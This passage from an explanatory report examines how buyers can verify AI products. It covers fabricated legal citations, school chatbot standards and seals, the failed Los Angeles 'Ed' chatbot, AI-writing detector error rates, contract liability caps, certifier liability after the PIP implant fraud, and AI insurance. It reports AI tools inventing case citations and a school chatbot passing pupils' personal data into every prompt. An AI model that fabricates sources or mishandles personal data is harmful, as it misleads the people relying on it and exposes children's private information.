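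Neither study gives an error rate for the products on sale in December 2026. Stanford ran its tests in spring 2024, and Vals collected its answers in July 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the Stanford percentages almost certainly understate how well today's tools perform. The firm should ask each vendor for a recent result on the current version, using new questions, because Vals published its questions and answers and newer models may have learned from them.

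Even a tool that outperforms the average lawyer needs checking. If each citation it supplies has a 1% chance of being wrong, a brief with 27 of them has about a 24% chance of containing at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.99²⁷).

### Lacey v. State Farm

A brief with 27 citations led to sanctions in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in Los Angeles. The sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn statements are in a filing at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff. In April 2025, a partner at Ellis George used CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool to research an outline, then emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI.

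An associate at K&L Gates drafted the brief and checked the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline, which he assumed somebody had already checked. The firm had blocked its lawyers from using specialist AI tools without training, but this policy did not protect against AI research emailed by a trusted colleague.

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute over evidence, couldn't find two of the authorities and asked the lawyers about them. Within hours they sent a new version that left out those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. They didn't mention AI until he demanded a fuller explanation.

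It is unclear which tool, if any, made the mistakes. The partner said that one of the tools might have returned false information or that he might have copied his notes wrongly, so the case doesn't prove that CoCounsel or Westlaw invented anything. But the mistakes happened even though the lawyers had specialist tools and the partner had already read the California bar's guidance on checking AI output.

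Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He expected them to tell colleagues that the research came from AI, to check the citations before filing, and to explain themselves fully once he had raised a problem. The order doesn't name the tools or discuss their reliability. He threw out the plaintiff's briefs on the issue and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He also refused the evidence she had sought, although she was not at fault. He didn't punish any lawyer individually, because he accepted their apologies as sincere.

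Checking would have been far cheaper. At ten minutes per citation, one lawyer could have checked all 27 in four and a half hours, for $2,250 at $500 an hour. But checking every statement by hand reduces the time that AI is supposed to save, as Magesh and colleagues point out. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the large law firm Paul Weiss tested a product for nearly a year and a half without developing firm measures of its benefit, partly because checking the output took so much work. Even so, a lawyer who finds the right case with AI and then reads it may still finish sooner than one who searches without AI. A firm can measure this by timing both methods, including the checks, on a few closed matters.

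### Garfield.Law

One regulator has, in a sense, approved an AI product for legal work. In May 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide its services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*, a polite reminder costs £2, a formal letter before a claim £7.50 and the court documents £50. Many small businesses would otherwise write off a £600 invoice, so a cheap service can be valuable even if imperfect.

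Approval took eight months. The SRA looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of hallucinations. The Law Gazette reports two conditions: the system must not propose case law, and the client must approve every step. The ban on case law is sensible because the firm then doesn't need to measure how often the system invents cases. Client approval is a weaker safeguard because a shopkeeper can confirm the amount of an unpaid invoice but may not notice that a claim form relies on the wrong contract term.

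Clients can infer from Garfield's authorisation that they are dealing with a regulated law firm and that a named solicitor answers for its work. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists that solicitor as Philip Young, a co-founder, who heads both legal practice and finance. Authorisation doesn't show the software's error rate, because it is a decision about the firm and not a published test of its software. The register also lists probate work and the administration of oaths among the activities Garfield may carry out, so the licence is much broader than the debt recovery service the public knows.

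Other law firms can offer Garfield's system under their own brand, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. They shouldn't treat the authorisation as a certificate for the software, because the SRA approved Garfield with Garfield's own solicitor and safeguards in place. A firm that puts its name on the letters needs its own solicitor to check them.

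## Schools and universities: product standards, seals and privacy labels

Most seals and labels on school products cover how the vendor handles pupils' data, which is easier to check than whether pupils are becoming too attached to a chatbot or worse at algebra because of it. Both harms can take months to show, so a school can't detect them as quickly as a lawyer can check an AI tool's answer by reading the case it cites.

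Suppose a secondary school in Leeds wants a homework chatbot for its 900 pupils. The vendor's website displays two American seals, a privacy badge and a statement that the product meets the government's safety standards for England.

### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education set out the standards in *Generative AI*, guidance for suppliers first published in January 2025. The guidance initially covered subjects such as filtering, monitoring, security and privacy. In January 2026 the department added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

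The additions are unusually specific. A chatbot should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should avoid phrases such as "I think", as well as names and characters that suggest a person. It should have time limits that pupils can't bypass. If it detects signs of distress, which can include a spike in night-time use, it should alert the staff member responsible for safeguarding.

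The department also holds the school's direct supplier responsible for standards that only a company further up the supply chain can meet. So the homework chatbot's vendor can't answer a question about filtering just by pointing to the model developer's safety report.

But nobody outside the vendor has to test any of this. The department says suppliers should provide "sufficient evidence" and do "sufficient testing", but it names no tester, issues no certificate and sets no maximum error rate. A vendor whose filter misses one harmful request in 50 could still say it works "effectively and reliably". On wrong answers, the department says only that a product should perform as intended and not sound more confident than it should. It gives no figure for how often a product's maths must be right.

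Vendors quickly declared that they comply. Nine days after the revision, Teachmate (2026), a platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards and presumably understand them, but the table is still a self-declaration. Oak National Academy, a public body that produces lesson materials, claims to exceed the standards in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited imagined examples of what the standards mean in practice, which suggests that honest vendors could read the same standard differently.

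Even so, the standards are more useful to a school than many certificates, because a teacher can test several of them in an hour with a pupil's account. The teacher can ask for a homework answer and see whether the chatbot gives a hint first, or say goodbye and see whether it tries to prolong the conversation. After warning the safeguarding lead, the teacher can also type what a distressed pupil might write and see whether an alert arrives. If five out of 20 such messages trigger no alert, the school knows the alerts are unreliable. Even if all 20 trigger alerts, the chatbot could still miss up to about 14% of similar messages.

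### American seals and privacy badges

Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, has offered a "Responsibly Designed AI" certification since 2024. The vendor submits documents and explanations about bias, privacy, transparency and human control. Assessors judge this account of the product but don't run a large test of its answers. Digital Promise also has a separate certification for products with a study linking their use to better results. That is closer to what a school wants to know, but the study can be correlational, and pupils who use a maths app most may do better because they are keener.

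1EdTech, a membership body of vendors and educational institutions, has a self-assessment rubric on which vendors describe how their AI uses data. It does run technical tests for another certification, which shows that a product can exchange information such as class lists and grades with a school's other software. This compatibility saves school technicians a lot of work, but it has almost nothing to do with safety.

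Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, publishes privacy ratings and AI risk assessments, which buyers can easily confuse. Reviewers base the privacy ratings on the vendor's policies, while testers use the product itself for the risk assessments. In 2025, testers asked AI assistants for teachers to write behaviour plans for pupils with typically white or typically Black names. Across the whole set of plans, they found differences between the two groups that a teacher who asked for only one plan could not have noticed. Common Sense has had a partnership with OpenAI since 2024, so schools should ask the usual questions about its independence, but this is the only scheme of the three whose testers regularly test how chatbots behave with children.

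Privacy badges vary just as much. iKeepSafe reviews a product's policies and data practices against American privacy laws. The Student Privacy Pledge was a promise that companies could sign without being assessed first, and hundreds did before its organisers retired it in 2025. Some vendors call themselves "FERPA certified", after the federal law on pupils' records. That law applies to schools, and the US Department of Education doesn't certify products under it.

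| Label | Who checks, and how | What it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English safety standards | The vendor declares | Filtering, privacy, learning, emotional dependence | Any outside test; any error rate |
| Digital Promise, Responsibly Designed AI | Assessors review the vendor's documents | Bias, privacy, transparency, human control | Wrong answers, emotional dependence, learning |
| 1EdTech AI data rubric | The vendor assesses itself | Use of data by the AI | How the product behaves |
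| 1EdTech interoperability | Technical tests | Exchange of data with other software | Safety |
| Common Sense privacy rating | Reviewers read policies | Privacy promises | Whether the vendor keeps them |
| Common Sense AI risk assessment | Testers use the product | Harmful content, bias, suitability for children | Effects over months; later versions |
| iKeepSafe | Reviewers examine policies and practices | Privacy law | Answers, emotional dependence, learning |

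None of these labels shows that pupils learn more with the product. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, calls research on how AI can help students extremely limited. One of the better experiments, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students using an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in maths practice than students without AI, which a vendor could truthfully advertise, but they scored 17% lower in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints largely avoided the loss.

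Most labels also don't cover emotional attachment. In January 2026 MagicSchool removed Raina, a companion-style chatbot, from the products that students use, amid concerns that children could form unhealthy relationships with it. *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026) reports that a school district in Oregon had introduced it to classrooms only weeks earlier. The English standards don't apply in Oregon, but anyone holding them could have objected on seeing the chatbot's name. A privacy review would not normally consider emotional attachment, because a chatbot can protect a child's data and still be a bad substitute for friends.

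### Ed, the Los Angeles chatbot

The best-documented failure of a school AI purchase is Ed, a chatbot launched in March 2024 by the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the US. Ed was meant to answer pupils' and parents' questions using the district's records. AllHere, a small Boston company, built it under a $6.2 million contract.

AllHere was best known for automated text messages to families, for example when a child missed school. It beat two other bidders. According to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*, a panel would have scored the bids under the district's rules, and a senior official later defended the choice by citing favourable press coverage of the company. It's hard to say what else the district checked. In September 2024, the news site The 74 asked for the district's records on how it had judged AllHere's qualifications.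 Seventeen months later, a paralegal emailed to ask whether the site still wanted them, as Keierleber and Moore reported in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (2026).

The warnings about data came from Chris Whiteley, a senior software engineer whom AllHere had laid off in April 2024. He told the district, its inspector general and state officials that Ed put pupils' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant, and shared it unnecessarily with other companies. He said seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that when someone typed "Hello", Ed supplied the student's grades and progress towards graduation. Nobody replied to Whiteley at first. The inspector general's investigators later interviewed him, and *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot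 misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) describes the inquiry. But the inspector general's reports for 2024 and 2025 don't mention AllHere.

By then the company was failing. It announced in mid-June 2024 that it had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched Ed off soon after. A spokesperson refused to answer questions about the chatbot's performance, according to The Markup's *California’s two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024). The district had paid about $3 million and maintains that it got what it paid for. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September.

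In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) alleges that she inflated the company's finances to raise millions of dollars. According to prosecutors, she told investors that AllHere had made about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had made about $11,000, and named school systems as customers that had no contract with it. The charges concern what she told investors and do not address whether Ed was safe. She pleaded not guilty. The court postponed conferences three times in 2025 while the two sides discussed a possible resolution, and the file showed no further activity as of March 2026. An August report mentions the charges but no plea deal or verdict.

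That August report, LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026), concerns the superintendent who had championed Ed. The board accused him of accepting $4,633 in travel and lodging from AllHere and attending dinners during the procurement. His lawyers dispute the allegations and say that earlier district inquiries into AllHere cleared him. He resigned in June, and Education Week (2026) reported that month that he had not been charged with a crime.

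Some ordinary checks would have helped the district, and others probably wouldn't.

| Check | Would it have shown the trouble? |
|---|---|
| Ask to see a similar chatbot working in another district | Very probably, since AllHere had never built one |
| Compare the price with the work | Probably |
| Phone the customers the company names | Probably, if it gave the district the same list that prosecutors say it gave investors |
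| Inspect a sample of the prompts sent to the model | Yes, if Whiteley's account is right |
| Read the contract and privacy terms | No, because the terms were good |
| Read the company's own financial figures | Probably not, if they were false |
| Test Ed's answers | Not the finances, and the data handling only by luck |

The education technology analyst Michael Feldstein guessed in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) that such a chatbot might cost ten times what AllHere was getting. Connecting a chatbot to many school record systems is known to be hard, so a bidder that had never done it should have had to explain its price.

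The contract required AllHere to follow the district's security policies and said the chatbot would discourage families from sharing personal details. A privacy reviewer who read only documents might well have approved the chatbot. A technician could have tested it better by creating a fictional pupil with invented grades, asking Ed when the library closes, and having AllHere show what it sent to the model. Professional investors were allegedly fooled too, and one still received assurances from the company in early summer 2024 (Keierleber's *The key investors who once touted L.A. Schools’ failed $6M AI chatbot* (2024)). A school should ask for audited accounts and arrange to get its data back if the vendor fails anyway.

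### AI-writing detectors

A school that uses an AI-writing detector relies on the vendor's accuracy figure when it decides whether a particular student cheated. Early detectors mainly measured how predictable the wording was, because language models tend to produce likely words. Newer ones are trained on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

When Turnitin launched its detector in 2023, it claimed a false-positive rate below 1% for documents it judged to be at least 20% AI-written. The company said it let about 15% of AI writing go undetected to keep the rate that low. It also tells teachers not to punish anyone based on the score alone.

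A detector with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 honest essays. If 500 students write 20 essays each and the errors are random, about 91 students (1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%) will have at least one honest essay flagged. The errors probably aren't random, though. If some students' writing style triggers the detector, fewer students will be affected, but they will be flagged repeatedly, and a second flag will look like confirmation when it is the same mistake.

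The proportion of flagged essays that students wrote themselves depends on how common cheating is, just as the proportion of brain-bleed alerts that are false depends on how common bleeds are. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 essays. The detector catches 850 of them and flags 90 that students wrote, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If AI wrote only 200, the detector catches 170 and flags 98 that students wrote, so more than a third of the flags are wrong.

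Independent tests have produced very different rates. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language test, mostly by Chinese speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the rate fell to 12%.

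That study is now dated. It used a small sample and early detectors, and it did not test Turnitin's. Turnitin later reported, from its own study, false-positive rates of about 1.4% for English learners and 1.3% for native speakers on essays of at least 300 words, both slightly above its 1% claim. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had false-positive rates near zero and was the only one that could stay below 0.5% without missing much AI text.

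| False-positive rate | Honest essays flagged in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Pangram, kept below 0.5% (Jabarian and Imas) | Fewer than 50 |
| Turnitin's 2023 claim, below 1% | Fewer than 100 |
| Turnitin's later figure for English learners, 1.4% | 140 |
| Average of seven early detectors on non-native essays, 61% (Liang and colleagues) | 6,100 |

AI detectors have improved since 2023, and it would be wrong to keep telling students otherwise. But Jabarian and Imas used texts such as news articles, reviews and résumés, not essays by students writing in a second or third language, so a university can't assume that detectors will be as accurate on its own students' work. A detector may also correctly flag a paragraph that a student polished with software when the rules allowed it.

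Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 after calculating that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. Australian Catholic University kept its detector until March 2025. Australia's ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. In each dismissed case, a student had to answer an accusation that didn't hold up, though not every case was the result of a detector's mistake.

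Universities are unusually well placed to test an AI-writing detector, because essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost certainly human. A university can run 3,000 of these essays through the detector and count every flag as an error. Thirty flags would put the true false-positive rate between about 0.7% and 1.4%. The university should count English learners separately and check that the vendor did not train the detector on the same essays, which is a real possibility if the vendor has stored them for years.

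### Why schools can verify least, and what buying together changes

Few other school products are so easy to check. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a hospital has clinicians who can compare a note with a recording. A school wants to know whether pupils learned more than they would have without the chatbot, and only a trial with a comparison group can show that. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each of the two groups needs about

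*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

pupils. A worthwhile effect in education might be 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. That takes about 1,570 pupils in each group, and more in practice because classmates resemble one another. The school in Leeds has 450 for each group if it enrols everybody, so it could reliably detect only an effect nearly twice that size.

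Schools also have less money for specialists, and no outside examiner routinely asks them how they tested a product. Teachers often sign up for free tools themselves, so the purchasing office may not know what is in use. Children are the most affected. They may not recognise when an answer is wrong, and they rarely complain about answers they find helpful.

Large districts have more staff, but even they have little bargaining power, as Los Angeles shows. In September 2026 the district blocked generative AI on pupils' devices, which surprised its own school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) attributes the block to a new policy on screen time, not to what had happened with Ed. Two months later Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's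 AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that the district, which has 389,000 pupils, was reviewing the announcement. A primary school in Leeds would have even less power to change such terms.

Joint purchasing helps districts most with bargaining. Thousands of American districts already use a common privacy agreement, and once a vendor has signed it with one district, others can often adopt the same terms without negotiating. Districts could use the same approach to ask for more, such as a look at live prompts or notice of model changes. A company like Google would also have to take a joint refusal more seriously than one from a single district.

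Australia and New Zealand also share the checking, through a scheme called Safer Technologies for Schools. A central team reviews vendors' answers and evidence on security, privacy and online safety, and schools can use the results. This spares a small school a review it couldn't do properly, but the scheme relies heavily on what vendors submit and doesn't measure learning.

A national body could run the trial that the Leeds school can't. Thirty schools with 120 pupils each would provide 3,600 pupils, enough for a rough estimate of an effect of 0.1 if pupils are randomised individually. The same body could send questions from fictional pupils to every homework chatbot on the market and publish how often each chatbot gave a wrong answer or missed a sign of distress. It would need to set minimum scores for accuracy, which Ontario's list of AI scribes lacked. The Leeds school would still have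 to spend its hour with a pupil's account, because a national test can't check whether alerts reach the school's own safeguarding lead.

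## Contracts, liability and insurance

Suppose the note-writing assistant records the wrong drug, the next doctor prescribes it, and the patient's injuries cost $2 million. The hospital pays the vendor $100,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. Even if the vendor was entirely to blame, the hospital could recover only 5% of the loss.

Caps like this are normal. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a broker's finding that AI contracts typically limit liability to a year's fees and include no warranty of performance. OpenAI's standard business terms have the same cap, so a vendor that builds on its models can't recover much of the loss from OpenAI either. The main exception is intellectual property claims against customers, which several large developers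 promise to cover.

### Terms that make a certificate enforceable

A certificate in a sales folder often has no contractual force, because many contracts say that the signed document is the entire agreement. This makes it hard to sue over anything else the salesperson handed over. A hospital should therefore attach the certificate to the contract and add a warranty, which is a promise that certain facts are true and lets the hospital claim damages if they are not. The warranty could read: "The vendor warrants that the attached certificate is valid, that its scope includes this product and the teams that build it, and that the vendor knows of no reason for the issuer to suspend it."

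The vendor in the example couldn't honestly sign that, because its template team works outside the certificate's scope. Learning this before the purchase probably helps the hospital more than a right to damages afterwards.

| Term | What it secures | Why vendors resist | What a small buyer can get instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the certificate is valid and covers this product | Damages or a way out if it doesn't | They don't control the issuer | A signed statement of scope and version, attached to the contract |
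| Access to the full report | Exceptions, exclusions and test results | It contains secrets, and every customer will ask | A supervised reading on a video call |
| Notice of model changes | Time to rerun local tests | They update often, and the developer may give them little warning | Notice when the model itself changes, plus the public change log |
| Incident notice | Warning of faults that other customers found | Early reports may be wrong, and lawyers may use them | Prompt notice of faults that could injure someone |
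| Right to test and publish results | Evidence for this buyer and for others | They fear bad publicity and unfair tests | A right to test, and to share results with regulators and other customers after the vendor has had 30 days to reply |
| Audit rights | A check that controls work in practice | Visits take staff time and may expose other customers' data | Written answers once a year, or a joint audit with other customers |
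| Suspension if the certificate lapses | A right to stop using the product and stop paying | Renewals can run late through no fault of theirs | A 60-day grace period, then free exit and a refund of prepaid fees |

A small hospital should put most of its negotiating effort into getting notice of model changes and the right to leave the contract without penalty. An honest vendor gives up little by agreeing to these terms, and the hospital can use them without hiring anyone. A hospital with no auditors will rarely exercise audit rights, even though they sound stronger.

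The cap on liability applies to these promises too, unless the contract makes an exception. A large buyer might get a separate cap of five times annual fees for a false certificate, which would raise the most the hospital could recover in the example to $500,000. Courts generally won't let a company cap its liability for its own fraud, but the hospital would have to prove that the vendor knew the certificate was false.

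Bargaining is easier when the buyer can point to a rule. At the roundtable behind the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), banks said they quote federal guidance to vendors who resist their requests, and feared losing this leverage if regulators made the guidance less detailed. They said many young vendors don't know what banks have to ask. A hospital or school may therefore do better with a letter that gives the reason for each request than with a long questionnaire. The association also wants examiners to look at a bank's "circuit breakers", the contractual rights and backup arrangements that let it isolate a failing system and switch to something else. For a hospital, the equivalent would be a contractual right to switch the assistant off immediately without penalty.

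### Who answers to the person harmed

An injured patient will usually claim against the hospital first. The hospital owes patients reasonable care whatever software it uses, and a certificate is at most evidence that it took some care. A hospital that tested 200 of the software's notes, acted on the errors and told doctors to check every draft is in a much better position than one that only kept the certificate on file. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would apply to a bank whose AI service agent gives a customer the wrong dispute deadline.

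The contract sets what the vendor owes the hospital. The vendor may also be directly liable to the patient under negligence or product liability law, and the liability cap in the contract doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it.

The certifier's position is the least certain because neither the hospital nor the patient hired it. Courts have disagreed for decades about whether people can sue a certifier they didn't hire. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. In 1995 Britain's House of Lords refused to let cargo owners sue a ship classification society whose surveyor had allowed a damaged ship to sail a few days before it sank.

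If a certificate is false, IANS warned in its analysis of the Delve allegations, liability may fall on the companies that relied on it.

### The PIP breast implants

The longest test of whether a certifier owes a duty to people it has no contract with concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. EU law required an outside assessment, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design file and inspect the company periodically. It could also make unannounced visits and test products.

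According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone. PIP became insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed after the discovery, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that inspecting the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

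The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But they must be alert, and if they come across evidence that a device may not comply, they must take all the steps necessary to deal with it. The court's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), adds that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national law decides when patients can claim damages from them. In June 2017, Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim.

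French courts started from the same EU ruling but mostly reached the opposite conclusion, because of PIP's raw-material records. Jones Day (2019) explains that the TÜV companies had said they checked these records. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that they should then have investigated further, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, roughly €40 million in all. According to the summary on the French appeal courts' website (Cours d'appel, 2021), PIP hid its home-made gel during the annual audits, and surprise checks would necessarily have exposed this.

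Other French judges partly disagreed. The Paris appeal court found TÜV partly liable but rejected many of the claims, and TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the decision contradicted one from Versailles a few months earlier. The Cour de cassation ruled on four of these cases in May 2023. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's responsibility, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the matter to Lyon.

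Both accounts omit that, in several cases, the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance stood, but the finding on when that failure began to matter did not. In one of the May judgments, the Cour de cassation (2023) faulted an appeal court for blaming TÜV for implants certified from April 2001, although the appeal court had itself found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. A woman who received her implants before that audit therefore has a weaker case against the certifier. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

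TÜV says that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud, and the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim. TÜV also says that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The law firm CMS warns in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it, and that certifiers may owe distributors, as well as patients, a duty to inspect thoroughly.

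The women sued TÜV partly because hardly anyone else could pay compensation. A French court capped the cover from PIP's insurer, Allianz, at €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. That would be €150 each for the 20,000 women represented by one lawyer.

### What carries over to AI

The duty to be alert would transfer easily to an audit of the assistant. Suppose the vendor shows an auditor a quality file with no serious errors, but the auditor also has a complaints log listing 40 wrong drugs. The auditor doesn't have to grade thousands of notes, but under the French reasoning it can't sign without finding out why the two records differ.

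The legal basis transfers less well to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because TÜV was doing a job that EU law had created to protect patients. A firm that certifies a vendor under ISO/IEC 42001 works under a private contract, so a patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where the *Good Housekeeping* and shipping cases support opposite conclusions. The closest match to TÜV's role is a notified body that assesses an AI medical device. EU device law has become stricter since PIP and now requires a surprise audit at least once every five years.

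It would also be harder than in the PIP cases to show that the certifier's failure caused the injury. PIP's secret gel was a physical fault that stayed in the implant, whereas a wrong drug may appear in only one note out of a thousand, written by a model that the vendor installed after the audit. The patient would have to show that a careful auditor would have found the weakness and that the vendor would then have fixed it in time. The PIP cases had also been running for well over a decade by 2024, so a hospital shouldn't budget for compensation from a certifier.

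### The EU's new product liability rules

A patient in the EU will soon find it easier to claim against the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

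Several of the rules bear directly on certificates:

- A certificate is not a defence in itself. If the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes a defect.
- Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as an evaluation report that the hospital never managed to see. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
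- A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.
- A maker stays responsible for defects that come from its own updates. A large enough update counts as a new product, so an assistant first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules in 2027.

The hospital doesn't normally count as a maker, but it could become one if it substantially modified the assistant on its own. The directive doesn't list certifiers among the companies that can be held liable, so claims against them, like those brought by women with PIP breast implants, will still depend on national law.

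The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by taking the wrong drug can claim under them, but a loan applicant turned down because of a faulty score can't, and neither can a law firm's client who lost a case over an invented citation. A pupil falsely accused of cheating could claim only for a medically recognised psychological injury.

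Even patients may find it difficult to claim compensation. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the EU's product liability reform keeps the limits that made the old directive "largely ineffective". The EU also withdrew a proposed companion law on AI liability in 2025. In Britain, the law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so an injured patient would generally have to prove negligence.

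### Assurances in American courts

No American court appears to have decided, in 2025 or 2026, whether a buyer can rely on an AI vendor's certificate. The nearest case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants say Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that they could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used it, and in May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. These rulings make it easier to sue a vendor directly, but they don't protect an employer that believed the vendor's promises.

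Regulators have acted against AI vendors over their accuracy claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Workado, which had advertised its AI-writing detector as 98% accurate when independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. The order bars Workado from making such claims without evidence, but it gave nothing to students whom the detector may have wrongly flagged. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records, over an advertised rate of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000. The state thought the figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. A hospital that wants to recover money over such a claim still needs the figure in its contract.

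### Insurance tied to a certificate

Some vendors now offer insurance along with the certificate. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, arranges liability cover for AI vendors and their customers, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that its price and availability depend directly on the audit results. Fortune (2025) gives examples of what it might cover, such as a sales agent that leaks customers' personal data or a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, from the promotional newsletter whyyoushouldjoin, lists cover for invented answers, data leaks, intellectual property claims and faulty actions with software tools, with limits of up to $50 million.

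ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Its certificate doesn't extend to agents that customers build on its platform. ElevenLabs says those agents are "up to 75%" of the way to certification, so a clinic that buys one from another vendor should ask whether that agent has its own certificate and insurance.

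Policy wording is rarely public. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with the public claims made for 26 insurance products and exclusions. AIUC's claims were the broadest, covering 44 of the 55, but the paper warns that marketing doesn't show what an insurer would pay. None of the products covered the combined losses if one developer's model failed at many customers at once. The coverage listed by Armilla, a rival of AIUC, includes financial loss, privacy breaches and property damage, but doesn't mention injury to a patient.

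Liability insurance pays only what the vendor legally owes, so a liability cap in the contract can make a large policy nearly useless to the hospital. If the cap is $100,000, a $50 million policy will pay the hospital at most $100,000. The hospital should ask the vendor to raise the cap to the policy limit, or ask the insurer to cover the hospital directly. It should also ask what happens if the vendor lied to get the policy. Allianz tried to void its cover for the French breast implant maker PIP on that ground, but a French court still ordered it to compensate 29 women.

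The hospital's own insurance may not fill the gap. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies. One insurer's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which can leave some losses uncovered. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* suggests asking the broker whether the policy pays when the company's own AI causes a loss without an attacker.

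### Whether an insurer's money makes its tests more credible

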